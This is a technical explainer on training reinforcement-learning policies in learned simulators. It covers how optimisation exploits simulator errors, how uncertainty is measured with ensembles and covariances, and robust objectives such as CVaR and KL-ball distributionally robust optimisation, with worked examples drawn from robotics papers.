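# Training decision policies that are robust to errors in a learned simulator, without making them over-conservative

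## Why a policy trained in a learned simulator can fail in the real world

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. This takes many trials. Where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, engineers can fit a model to recorded data and train the program inside it. This model, called a *learned simulator* or *world model*, takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next and what reward follows. The simulator is wrong in places, and a program that searches for high reward tends to find those places. Robust training methods counter this by also training the program in altered versions of the simulator. Taken too far, these methods produce a program that avoids so much risk that it achieves little.

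### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some *state*, the decision-maker takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*, and the world moves to a next state. For a robot arm that has to put a banana on a plate, the state might include the positions of the arm and the banana, an action is a small movement of the gripper, and the reward is 1 once the banana is on the plate and 0 before that. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

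The policy should maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a faster policy has a slightly higher return. J(π, M) denotes the average return of policy π in a world M.

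A common way to improve a policy is the *policy gradient*. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial page, gives the idea in a sentence: raise the probability of actions that led to higher return, and lower the probability of actions that led to lower return. In symbols,

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make an action more likely. The *advantage* A is how much better that action does than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, and left brings a return of 3 while right brings 1. The average is 2, so left has an advantage of +1 and right has −1, and the update makes left more likely. The update would be the same if the return of 3 came from a mistake in the simulator.

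### How a learned simulator works

Murphy describes a common simulator design, which the Dreamer systems of Hafner and colleagues use with variations. An *encoder* compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the *latent state*. The *latent dynamics* takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, usually as a probability distribution. A *decoder* turns a latent state back into an image, and a *reward head* predicts the reward. To fit the simulator, engineers run recorded sequences through it and adjust all four parts together so that the decoded images and predicted rewards match the recorded ones, and the predicted latent state matches the one the encoder computes from the next recorded image. The fitted simulator, before any perturbation, is the *nominal model*, M̂.

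The policy then trains on *imagined rollouts*. The encoder turns a real observation into a starting latent state. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and the policy gradient is computed as if the sequence had really happened. Latent-space designs can skip the decoder during these rollouts, which saves a lot of computation. Dreamer 4 fits its simulator to 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, first trains its policy by imitation, and then improves it in imagination without any real play.

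From the second step of a rollout onwards, the learned simulator makes predictions from its own output instead of real data, so errors compound. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving the real system's path, only about 37 per cent of 100-step rollouts would still be on it at the end. Murphy therefore suggests keeping rollouts short and starting them from states that the real system has visited, at many points along each recorded sequence.

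### Why optimisation finds the errors

Compounding errors do more harm than added noise would, because training favors actions whose values the simulator overestimates. Suppose 10 actions are all truly worth 0, and the simulator predicts each one's value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy takes the action with the highest prediction, which averages about 1.54, although the action's true value is 0. With 100 actions, the highest prediction averages about 2.5.

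Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* summarises their Bayesian remedy, which is to start with a prior belief about the true values and update it on each estimate only as much as that estimate's accuracy justifies. In the simplest case, where the prior and the error are both normal with equal variance, the corrected estimate is halfway between the original estimate and the prior mean. This correction requires knowing how large the errors are, which an ordinary simulator doesn't report.

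Real data cover some actions well and others hardly at all, and the resulting unequal errors make the problem worse. Suppose that 90 of the 100 actions are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and 10 are rare, with errors of standard deviation 1. The true values are still all 0. One of the 10 rare actions then has the highest prediction more than 99 times in 100, so optimisation steers the policy to the actions with the least data. A neural network's errors on neighbouring actions are correlated, so the independent draws in this example overstate the number of separate chances for a large overestimate. On the other hand, a policy chooses a sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

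A simulator with small errors everywhere would be safe. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the relevant result, the simulation lemma. Let ε be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the real and the simulated probabilities of the next state (measured in total variation, the greatest difference in the probability of any event). Then for every policy

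|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ C · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where C is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. An ε of 0.001 therefore allows a gap of the order of 10, when rewards of at most 1 per step can add up to no more than 100. So even uniform accuracy buys a fairly loose guarantee over long horizons.

A learned simulator is rarely accurate everywhere, because that would take data from every part of the state space. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that driving on a road should not require an accurate model of all the ways a car can tumble and crash. Engineers instead have a simulator that is accurate on the states in the data. Improving the policy changes which states it visits, and the simulator may be wrong about the new ones.

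One approach treats training the policy and the simulator as a game between two players. The policy player maximises J(π, M̂), the return of policy π in the simulator M̂. The model player minimises the simulator's prediction error on the states that the current policy visits in reality. If both players are close to their best responses at the same time, the policy's shortfall against the best possible policy has a bound with three terms. Two of them shrink with more computing and more data. The third is the distance between the states that the *optimal* policy would visit in reality and those it would visit in the simulator, and it can stay large even when the simulator is perfect on everything the current policy does. If the simulator overrates an action, the policy tries it in the real world and the new data correct the simulator, but the policy may never try an action that the simulator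 underrates, which would leave that error uncorrected.

### Objective mismatch

Engineers fit the simulator for *likelihood*, so that it gives high probability to the observations that actually followed, but they train the policy for return. This difference in objectives is called *objective mismatch*, and it causes trouble even on familiar states. Murphy gives the example of a simulator with limited capacity that predicts images. Most pixels belong to the background, so predicting the background well lowers the error more than predicting a small moving object well, even though the object may be the only thing that matters for control.

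The table below shows the same problem with two actions, using invented numbers. A robot can grasp an object from the side or from above, and nearly all the recorded attempts are from the side. The values are probabilities of success.

| | Share of the data | True value | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp from the side | 99% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grasp from above | 1% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
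| Average error over the data | | | 0.016 | 0.100 |
| Grasp that the policy learns | | | from above | from the side |
| True success of that policy | | | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Simulator 1 has about a sixth of the average error of Simulator 2, so anyone comparing the two on held-out data would choose Simulator 1. But it reverses the ranking of the two grasps, and the policy trained in it succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 80. Simulator 2 still ranks the grasps correctly because it is off by the same amount, 0.10, on both. One response is to train simulators to predict rewards or values instead of whole images, so that their capacity goes to what matters for the decision. This reduces the mismatch between prediction accuracy and policy performance, but predicted rewards can still be badly wrong for actions that rarely appear in the data.

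### Success in imagination, failure on the robot

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documents the problem in robotics and tries to fix it. Its policies are vision–language–action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning is then meant to improve them. Reinforcement learning on real robots is impractical because a standard algorithm can need close to a thousand attempts at the task for each update. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a video model with about five billion parameters as the simulator. It generates the next eight frames from a few earlier frames and the next eight actions. A separate classifier estimates from a generated frame whether the task is complete, and the reward is 1 if its estimate is 0.5 or higher.

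In one of the paper's examples, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the real arm fails at it. The paper calls this kind of systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes *hallucination*. The false success earns a reward, so the policy gradient makes the actions that led to it more likely.

They address the mismatch in three ways. To keep the video stable, they always give the simulator the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, and they add noise to the recent frames during fitting so that the model learns to handle its own imperfect output. To reduce the number of steps over which errors compound, they start some imagined rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail, and they exclude everything after the first imagined success from the policy update. Finally, they interrupt training once to collect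 new attempts with the improved policy and refit the simulator to them. They call this last step PACE, and it is a single round of the alternation between updating the policy and refitting the model that Rajeswaran and colleagues analyse.

The main tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks in a hand-built physics simulator that stands in for the real world. The average success rate over its four groups of tasks rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, has nearly the same figures (39.9 to 69.2) and adds comparisons in which each method used 2,500 recorded attempts per group. Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark reached 44.6 per cent, and WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a learned simulator without these safeguards, reached 46.2. On the group with the longest tasks, WMPO started and ended at 13.7 per cent, while WoVR reached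 35.8, which fits the account of compounding errors.

The most informative experiment is about where the data come from. The untrained policy succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time on two of the task groups.

| Data for the simulator | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

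A thousand attempts from the improved policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand more of the old kind. In the training curves, success in the simulator could keep climbing before the refit while success in the benchmark lagged behind, and the two moved closer together afterward. Still, most of the gain over the starting policy came before any refit, so a simulator can be useful even when a policy can partly exploit it.

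On physical robots, the average rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent on a Franka arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent on an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm with noisier estimates of its own position. These runs did not include the refit, which would have required collecting more data on the hardware. Instead, Jiang and colleagues gathered the simulator's data from several versions of the starting policy, saved at different points in its training, to cover a wider range of actions. The robot results therefore support the approach as a whole but do not test the refit. A follow-up, *HaWMPO* (2026), adds a model that scores each imagined rollout for hallucination, so that unreliable rollouts harm the policy update less.

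False successes occur in more than one simulator. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven learned simulators with real and conventionally simulated robots and finds substantial differences in how, and at what stage of a task, policies fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave released robot simulators action sequences that had failed when executed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, one simulator assigned 79 per cent of 484 failures a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicted success. It ranked a success above a failure about half the time. A plausible reason is that the training data usually contain one action per situation, so a simulator can predict the outcome correctly from the situation alone, without learning what a different action would have led to.

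Xu and colleagues corrected much of this by altering successful demonstrations, executing the altered versions, and fine-tuning the simulator on the outcomes. The share of failures given a high value fell to 30 per cent in one run and averaged 38 per cent over four. In the first of these runs, the simulator also predicted failure for 38 per cent of the attempts that had succeeded, up from 31 per cent. On another group of tasks, the simulator gave a high value to only 2.5 per cent of failures before fine-tuning, but it also gave a low value to nearly all the successes. Such uniformly low values keep a policy from learning actions that succeed only in the simulator, but they give it no information about which action to take.

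### Trusting the nominal model or training against its errors

Jiang and colleagues improve M̂ where the policy is likely to go, but they still train the policy to maximise J(π, M̂), the return in a single fitted simulator, as if that simulator were accurate. This is sensible when new data are easy to collect and a failed attempt does little harm. The alternative is to accept that M̂ will be wrong somewhere and train the policy on a range of models or states that the data do not rule out, for instance several simulators fitted to the same data.

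Suppose one policy earns 10 in the nominal model and 2 in another model that fits the data about equally well, while a second policy earns 7 and 6. The first policy is better if we trust the nominal model. The second is better if we weight the two models equally or compare only the worst results, but choosing it gives up 3 points if the nominal model is right. Now add a third model that barely fits the data, in which both policies earn −5 and doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing now has the best worst-case result. The return given up for robustness therefore depends on which model errors we consider possible and how much weight we give the bad ones.

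## What the simulator's uncertainty is and how perturbed states are drawn from it

To make a policy robust to a simulator's errors, engineers need to train it on plausible alternatives to the simulator's predictions. Many methods generate these by adding noise to the predictions in proportion to some measure of the simulator's uncertainty. Whether that noise resembles the real errors depends on what the measure captures.

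### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose a robot pushes a block many times in the same way, and the block slides a slightly different distance each time. This randomness is *aleatoric uncertainty*, and recording more pushes would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of the dynamics. With only three recorded pushes, even the average distance is uncertain, but more pushes would allow us to estimate it accurately.

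The two add up. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics. For one number in the next state, s′, and a given state and action, the law of total variance gives

Var(s′) = E_θ[ Var(s′ | θ) ] + Var_θ( E[s′ | θ] ),

where θ ranges over the values that are plausible given the data. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the averages is the epistemic part. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) applies this formula to a handful of networks fitted to the same data. Suppose five networks each predict a variance of 1 for the distance in centimetres. For a familiar push their means are 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1, and for an unfamiliar one they are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The aleatoric part is 1 both times, while the epistemic part is 0.004 for the familiar push and 8 for the unfamiliar one.

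The boundary between the two also depends on the simulator's inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that a quantity a model can't identify from its inputs acts like irreducible noise for that model. A single frame of a block doesn't show friction, so friction's effects are effectively random for a simulator that takes one frame as input. Several frames of the block sliding could make them predictable.

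### What each device measures

A network can predict a probability distribution instead of a single next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian with mean μ(s, a) and covariance Σ(s, a), and fits both so that the recorded next states have high probability. The covariance then measures aleatoric uncertainty.

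The *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), the simulator design used in the Dreamer systems, contains two such distributions. A recurrent network updates the model's memory, h, from the previous latent state and action. The latent dynamics gives a distribution over the current latent state from h alone. The encoder gives a narrower one from h and the current image together, so its spread reflects only what the image does not determine, such as the position of an object hidden behind the arm. Some versions use Gaussians with a separate variance for each latent number. Others use categorical variables, for instance 32 with 32 possible values each. Categorical variables have class probabilities instead of a covariance matrix, but their spread still measures aleatoric uncertainty.

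An *ensemble* consists of several networks with different random starting weights, often fitted to different resamples of the data. Where data are plentiful, the networks converge on similar predictions, and elsewhere they extrapolate differently. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, attach K small networks to the simulator DreamerV3. Each network fₖ predicts the encoding of the next image, and their disagreement is

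u(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f̄ is their average prediction. If the outcome is pure noise, all the networks learn the same average, so u shrinks as data accumulate although the outcome stays unpredictable. That is how a measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave.

The ideal measure of the simulator's uncertainty is a *posterior over models*, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each possible model given the data. Computing it exactly is infeasible for neural networks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) approximates it with an ensemble of N models, each given probability 1/N. In a test with two slot-machine arms and data on only one, the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the arm without data.

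The table follows a similar one by Chua and colleagues.

| Device | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| One network, single prediction | no | no |
| One network, Gaussian or categorical prediction | yes | no |
| Ensemble of single predictions | no | yes |
| Ensemble of Gaussian predictions | yes | yes |
| Posterior over probabilistic models | yes | yes |

### Why a single covariance doesn't measure ignorance

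With one output, the loss for fitting a Gaussian to a recorded transition is, up to constants,

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

If the data contain many outcomes for the same state and action, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of μ, so σ is larger where outcomes vary more. But a state and action that never occur in the data don't affect the loss, so a σ of 0.01 there fits as well as a σ of 100. The σ that the network outputs there depends on weights fitted to other data. Chua and colleagues call such variances arbitrary. *World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that single networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The simulator may put the block in the wrong place with a tiny variance, and every sample will miss the true position.

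Some methods use predicted variances as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. One heuristic in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) takes the largest covariance that any ensemble member predicts. This can work because only one member has to extrapolate to a large covariance, but it needs several networks.

Even on familiar states, an RSSM's variance can be wrong. In *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker and Neumann (2022) trace this to how the model is trained. The encoder estimates each latent state from the observations so far and can't use later ones to revise the estimate. They give the example of a person who says that a box contains a hamster and then sees a cat jump out. If the person can't revise the first belief, they have to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Errors in the RSSM's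 earlier estimates similarly inflate its transition variance, as if the world were more random than it is. On a simple linear system with a true transition variance of 0.01, the RSSM objective produced a much larger variance, while an objective that allowed revision recovered the true one. Noise drawn from an RSSM's covariance may therefore be too large on states covered by the training data, as well as arbitrary on states outside it.

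### When ensembles agree on a wrong prediction

Ensemble members can also be wrong in the same way. Khan and Šiljak tested three networks on a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. The networks predict the features a fixed image encoder would produce, and a separate readout converts these into positions so that the error can be measured in pixels. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their position error was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step.

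They then made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after each push. The one-step error rose to 2.79 times its earlier value, but disagreement among the three networks fell to 0.77 times its earlier value. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. The networks made almost no use of the block's motion between frames, so none of them could pick up the new sliding behaviour, and a larger ensemble of the same kind wouldn't help. They were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model they copied, but that model didn't use the motion either.

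*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in RSSMs, based on 50-step imagined rollouts on four simulated control tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement among five networks began high and soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The rollouts seem to drift towards latent states that are common in the data, whether or not the real system would go there. Predicted rewards were also too high. A method that scales its noise by disagreement would add the least noise late in such a rollout, when the error is largest.

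### Drawing perturbed states from the latent space

Whatever the source of the covariance, the sampling itself is simple. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, do it in four steps:

1. Encode the state s and action a to get a mean z and a covariance Σ(s, a).
2. Draw M latent vectors from N(z, Σ). In practice this means finding a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, drawing vectors εᵢ of independent standard normal numbers, and computing zᵢ = z + Lεᵢ.
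3. Decode each zᵢ into a perturbed state s̃ᵢ.
4. Let the policy choose an action aᵢ in each s̃ᵢ, and let the simulator predict the reward for s̃ᵢ and aᵢ.

The M states form a *perturbation group*, and Sim2Act trains the policy by comparing rewards within it. Since Σ comes from a single simulator, it has the weaknesses described above. An alternative is the covariance of the ensemble's mean predictions μ_b,

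Σ_epi = (1/B) · Σ_b (μ_b − μ̄)(μ_b − μ̄)ᵀ,

where B is the number of members and μ̄ is the average of their means. This matrix has rank at most B − 1. With five members and a latent state of 30 numbers, the noise would therefore move the state in at most four independent directions and leave the other 26 untouched.

Step 4 affects what the policy learns. Suppose a block is 10 cm from the gripper and the perturbed state puts it at 12 cm. If the simulator computes the reward at 12 cm, as in Sim2Act, reaching 12 cm succeeds, and the policy learns the right action for one more position. If the policy is given 12 cm but the simulator computes the reward at 10 cm, reaching 12 cm misses the block. The policy then has to learn actions that work despite a wrong reading, such as opening the gripper wider.

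### Why nearby latent states can decode to impossible ones

Real states usually occupy a thin, curved part of the latent space. Suppose a simulator encodes a pendulum's angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), so that every real angle lies on a circle of radius 1. Adding independent noise to the two numbers moves the point off the circle, for instance to (0.7, 0), and a decoder trained only on points on the circle may turn that into a blurred or shortened pendulum.

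Separate variances for each latent number also ignore how parts of a scene move together. If a gripper is holding a block, the two positions must change by the same amount. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm on each position gives the gap between them a standard deviation of 2.8 cm, so many samples show a block floating next to a closed gripper. A full covariance matrix can represent this link, but no single Gaussian can represent separate possibilities. If a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a Gaussian fitted to both paths has its mean inside the obstacle.

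The difficulty grows with the number of dimensions, because small changes to every latent number add up. In 30 dimensions, a typical draw is about 5.4 standard deviations from the mean. RSSM training decodes samples from the encoder's distribution, so noise of that size usually gives sensible states. Larger noise, or noise from another source, may not, so some methods put calibrated limits on latent perturbations.

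### Perturbing the state, the transition or the whole model

Perturbing the present state can represent a camera error or an unusual starting position, while the dynamics stay the same. Perturbing the next-state distribution changes where an action leads, for example when a block sometimes catches on the table. Replacing the whole model changes the results of all actions together, as when the table is slippery everywhere for the entire rollout. A policy that tolerates camera errors may still fail on the slippery table because it was trained only with the original friction.

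The last two cases differ in how long an error lasts, which can matter more than its size over a long rollout. Suppose the simulator's error in predicting a position has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 at each step, and the errors add up over 100 steps. If the errors are independent, their variances add to 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1. If one error e is drawn at the start and repeated, the accumulated error is 100e, with a standard deviation of 10. At any single step, the error has the same distribution in both cases. In general, the standard deviation of the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps for independent errors and in proportion to the number of steps for a fixed error. Partly persistent errors fall in between. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, the standard deviation in this example is about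 4.1.

Feedback reduces both figures, but a fixed error still produces a larger spread than fresh noise. If a controller removes a tenth of the current deviation at every step, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.23 for fresh noise and 1 for a fixed error.

A simulator that underestimates friction does so at every step, so noise drawn independently at each step represents epistemic error poorly. Chua and colleagues compare picking a new ensemble member at each step with keeping the same member for a whole rollout. Only the second method separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread among rollouts from one member, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between the members' averages. In their tests on four simulated tasks, the sampling method mattered much less than the choice of model. However, their controller replans after every action, which probably corrects many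 errors before they accumulate.

Picking a new member at each step is nevertheless the usual practice, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026). This practice mixes the members' disagreement into the noise at every step, and on a simple random walk the resulting rollouts spread out much more than the real process. So it overstates the randomness of the world and, by the calculation above, understates the effect of an error that keeps the same direction throughout a rollout.

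*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Infoprop, which combines the ensemble members' Gaussians into one estimate of the aleatoric noise and samples from that. It uses disagreement between the members only to end a rollout, when the disagreement is too large at one step or too much has built up. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The policy gets no practice coping with epistemic errors, because training avoids the regions where they are large.

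Ni and colleagues instead draw one ensemble member for each imagined rollout and train a policy with memory. The policy can infer from the first few steps which dynamics it faces and adjust its later actions, which it could not do if the noise were redrawn at every step.

### When small latent errors help and when they harm

Noise in the latent state may also improve the simulator itself. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, study *latent representation errors*, which are errors that the encoder introduces into the latent state. They describe the simulator in continuous time, where the latent state changes over a short interval dt by

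dz = (q + εσ) dt + (q̄ + εσ̄) dB.

Here q and q̄ are the steady and random parts of the encoder's output, dB is a random increment with mean 0, and ε sets the size of the error. The *drift* σ shifts the latent state in a consistent direction, while σ̄ only scatters it.

For small errors without drift, they show that the expected loss equals the error-free loss plus extra terms, one of which depends on the loss's curvature. A one-dimensional case shows the idea. If e has mean 0 and variance v, then

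E[L(x + e)] ≈ L(x) + ½ L″(x) · v.

With v = 0.01, the noise adds 0.01 to the loss at a minimum with curvature 2, and 1 at a minimum with curvature 200. Fitting with noise therefore favours flat minima, where small disturbances change little. This is called *implicit regularisation* because the noise acts like a penalty that isn't written into the loss. If e has a non-zero mean m, the expansion gains a term L′(x) · m, which biases the result. The full theorem also contains terms that can have either sign, so it doesn't guarantee a benefit even without drift.

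The experimental evidence that modest errors help is indirect. Fang and colleagues trained DreamerV2 with batches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 sequences, since smaller batches give noisier gradients. They then tested the policies on rotated or partly masked images, and a batch size of 32 did best in five of six tests. But gradient noise differs from latent error, and batch size also changes how much data each update uses.

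Most of their experiments test a remedy for harmful errors, which is to penalise the simulator's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, so that an error in one latent state has less effect on the next. An error multiplied by 1.05 at each step grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its original size. The table gives average scores for two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, without and with the penalty.

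| Test condition | Walker, without | Walker, with | Quadruped, without | Quadruped, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 967 | 967 | 968 | 972 |
| Noise on 75% of the image | 447 | 685 | 170 | 305 |
| Image rotated by 30° | 198 | 226 | 389 | 611 |
| Gravity 6 instead of 9.8 | 750 | 906 | 875 | 753 |
| Gravity 2 instead of 9.8 | 381 | 679 | 329 | 401 |

The penalty did not reduce performance in the unperturbed case and improved it in all but one of the others. Fang and colleagues found that noise added to the latent states during training can do harm even when its mean is zero. With zero-mean noise of variance 5, Walker scored 43 without the penalty and 966 with it. With noise of non-zero mean and a variance between 0 and 5, it scored 495 without the penalty, so the variance of the noise can matter more than its mean.

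They also trained Walker directly on perturbed images. Training on images rotated by 10° raised the score at 20° from 392 to 695, compared with 424 for the Jacobian penalty. But the unperturbed score fell by 11 per cent, from 967 to 860, and the score with noise on 75 per cent of the image fell from 447 to 257. Training on one perturbation thus improved robustness to similar ones but reduced it for a different one.

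Becker and Neumann have more direct evidence that excess noise can be useful. When they changed the RSSM so that it could revise its past estimates, which should remove the overstated randomness, control performance fell on standard, nearly deterministic tasks. They suggest that the extra noise kept the simulator from making overconfident predictions. But a redesigned simulator with more accurate noise estimates did better than the RSSM on tasks with hidden objects, missing images, or sensors running at different rates.

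Noise is also harmful when it is large compared with the precision the task needs. Suppose a robot must pass its hand through a gap with 1 cm to spare on each side. Position noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm almost never causes a collision if the robot aims for the middle, so the policy learns to do that. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, even a perfectly aimed hand hits the side about 62 per cent of the time. If the penalty for a collision is as large as the reward for a success, the policy then gets the highest expected reward by not trying.

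## Objectives between the average case and the worst case

In the narrow-gap example, the policy gave up because large noise made trying worse on average than giving up. If the training objective gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, a policy may give up under much smaller noise. Objectives range from the average case, which uses the probabilities as they are, to the worst case, which puts all the weight on the worst outcome.

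A choice between two actions shows how these objectives differ. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, according to the nominal model.

### Averages over all models and over the worst ones

Let μ be a probability distribution over models, such as equal weights on the members of an ensemble. The average-case objective is

max_π E_{M∼μ}[ J(π, M) ].

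B wins with 0.9 against 0.5. *Domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, uses this objective. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes it as a risk-neutral attitude to model uncertainty.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction α of the results. For a random payoff X,

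CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of X, so F⁻¹(0.05) is the payoff at the 5th percentile. The worst 20 per cent of B's outcomes are the 10 per cent that pay 0 and another 10 per cent that pay 1. Their average is 0.5, so CVaR at 20 per cent is indifferent between the actions. A larger α favours B and a smaller one favours A. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

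The fraction can refer to outcomes or to models. If nine of ten equally likely ensemble members predict that B always yields 1 and one predicts that it always yields 0, B's CVaR over models at 20 per cent is 0.5. If all ten predict that B fails at random one time in ten, B's expected payoff is 0.9 in every model, so its CVaR over models is 0.9 for every α. CVaR over the pooled outcomes at 20 per cent is 0.5 in both cases. For a robot that repeats a task all day, random failures average out, but a wrong model can make every attempt fail. Queeney and Benosman therefore average over random outcomes and apply a risk measure such as CVaR only to the uncertainty about the model, at every step.

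### From a risk measure to an uncertainty set

CVaR is also the lowest average we can get by changing each outcome's probability from pᵢ to some qᵢ that is at most pᵢ/α. With α = 0.2, B's failure probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so its CVaR is again 0.5.

So CVaR is a case of *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which maximises the expected result under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set U:

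max_π min_{P∈U} J(π, P).

Queeney and Benosman prove this equivalence for a class of risk measures over models, where U contains reweighted versions of μ. Their method can therefore offer DRO's guarantee without searching for the worst distribution during training.

A common choice for U is a ball around the nominal distribution p̂, with distance given by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(q‖p̂) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ) ≤ ε.

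The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*, and ε is the radius. If B's failure probability rises to q, the divergence is

q log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.9).

This is 0.51 at q = 0.5 and log 10 ≈ 2.30 at q = 1. The table gives the value of B under each objective. The value of A is 0.5 under all of them, because its payoff is certain.

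| Objective | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | B |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.80 | B |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.50 | either |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | A |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.74 | B |
| KL ball, radius 0.51 | 0.50 | either |
| KL ball, radius 1 | 0.31 | A |
| KL ball, radius 2.30 | 0 | A |
| Hard worst case | 0 | A |

### Computing the worst case in a KL ball

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hard, but one extra number is enough. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. Let Vᵢ be the value of outcome i. We want the smallest Σ qᵢVᵢ in the ball. Instead of enforcing the limit on the divergence, we charge a price of 1/η for each nat above it:

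L(q, η) = Σ qᵢVᵢ + (1/η) · (KL(q‖p̂) − ε).

Inside the ball, the second term is zero or negative. The minimum of L over all q is therefore never higher than the worst case we are looking for. Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

qᵢ = p̂ᵢ · exp(−ηVᵢ) / Z, with Z = E_p̂[exp(−ηV)].

From this, log(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ) = −ηVᵢ − log Z, and so KL(q‖p̂) = −η E_q[V] − log Z. When we put this into L, the two terms with E_q[V] cancel, which leaves −(1/η) log Z − ε/η. Every positive η thus gives a lower bound on the worst case. Because the problem is convex, the best of these bounds is exact:

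min E_q[V] = max_{η>0} { −(1/η) log E_p̂[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η }.

If the radius is so large that the worst case is the minimum, the bound approaches that minimum as η goes to infinity. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses this form, while other papers write λ for 1/η.

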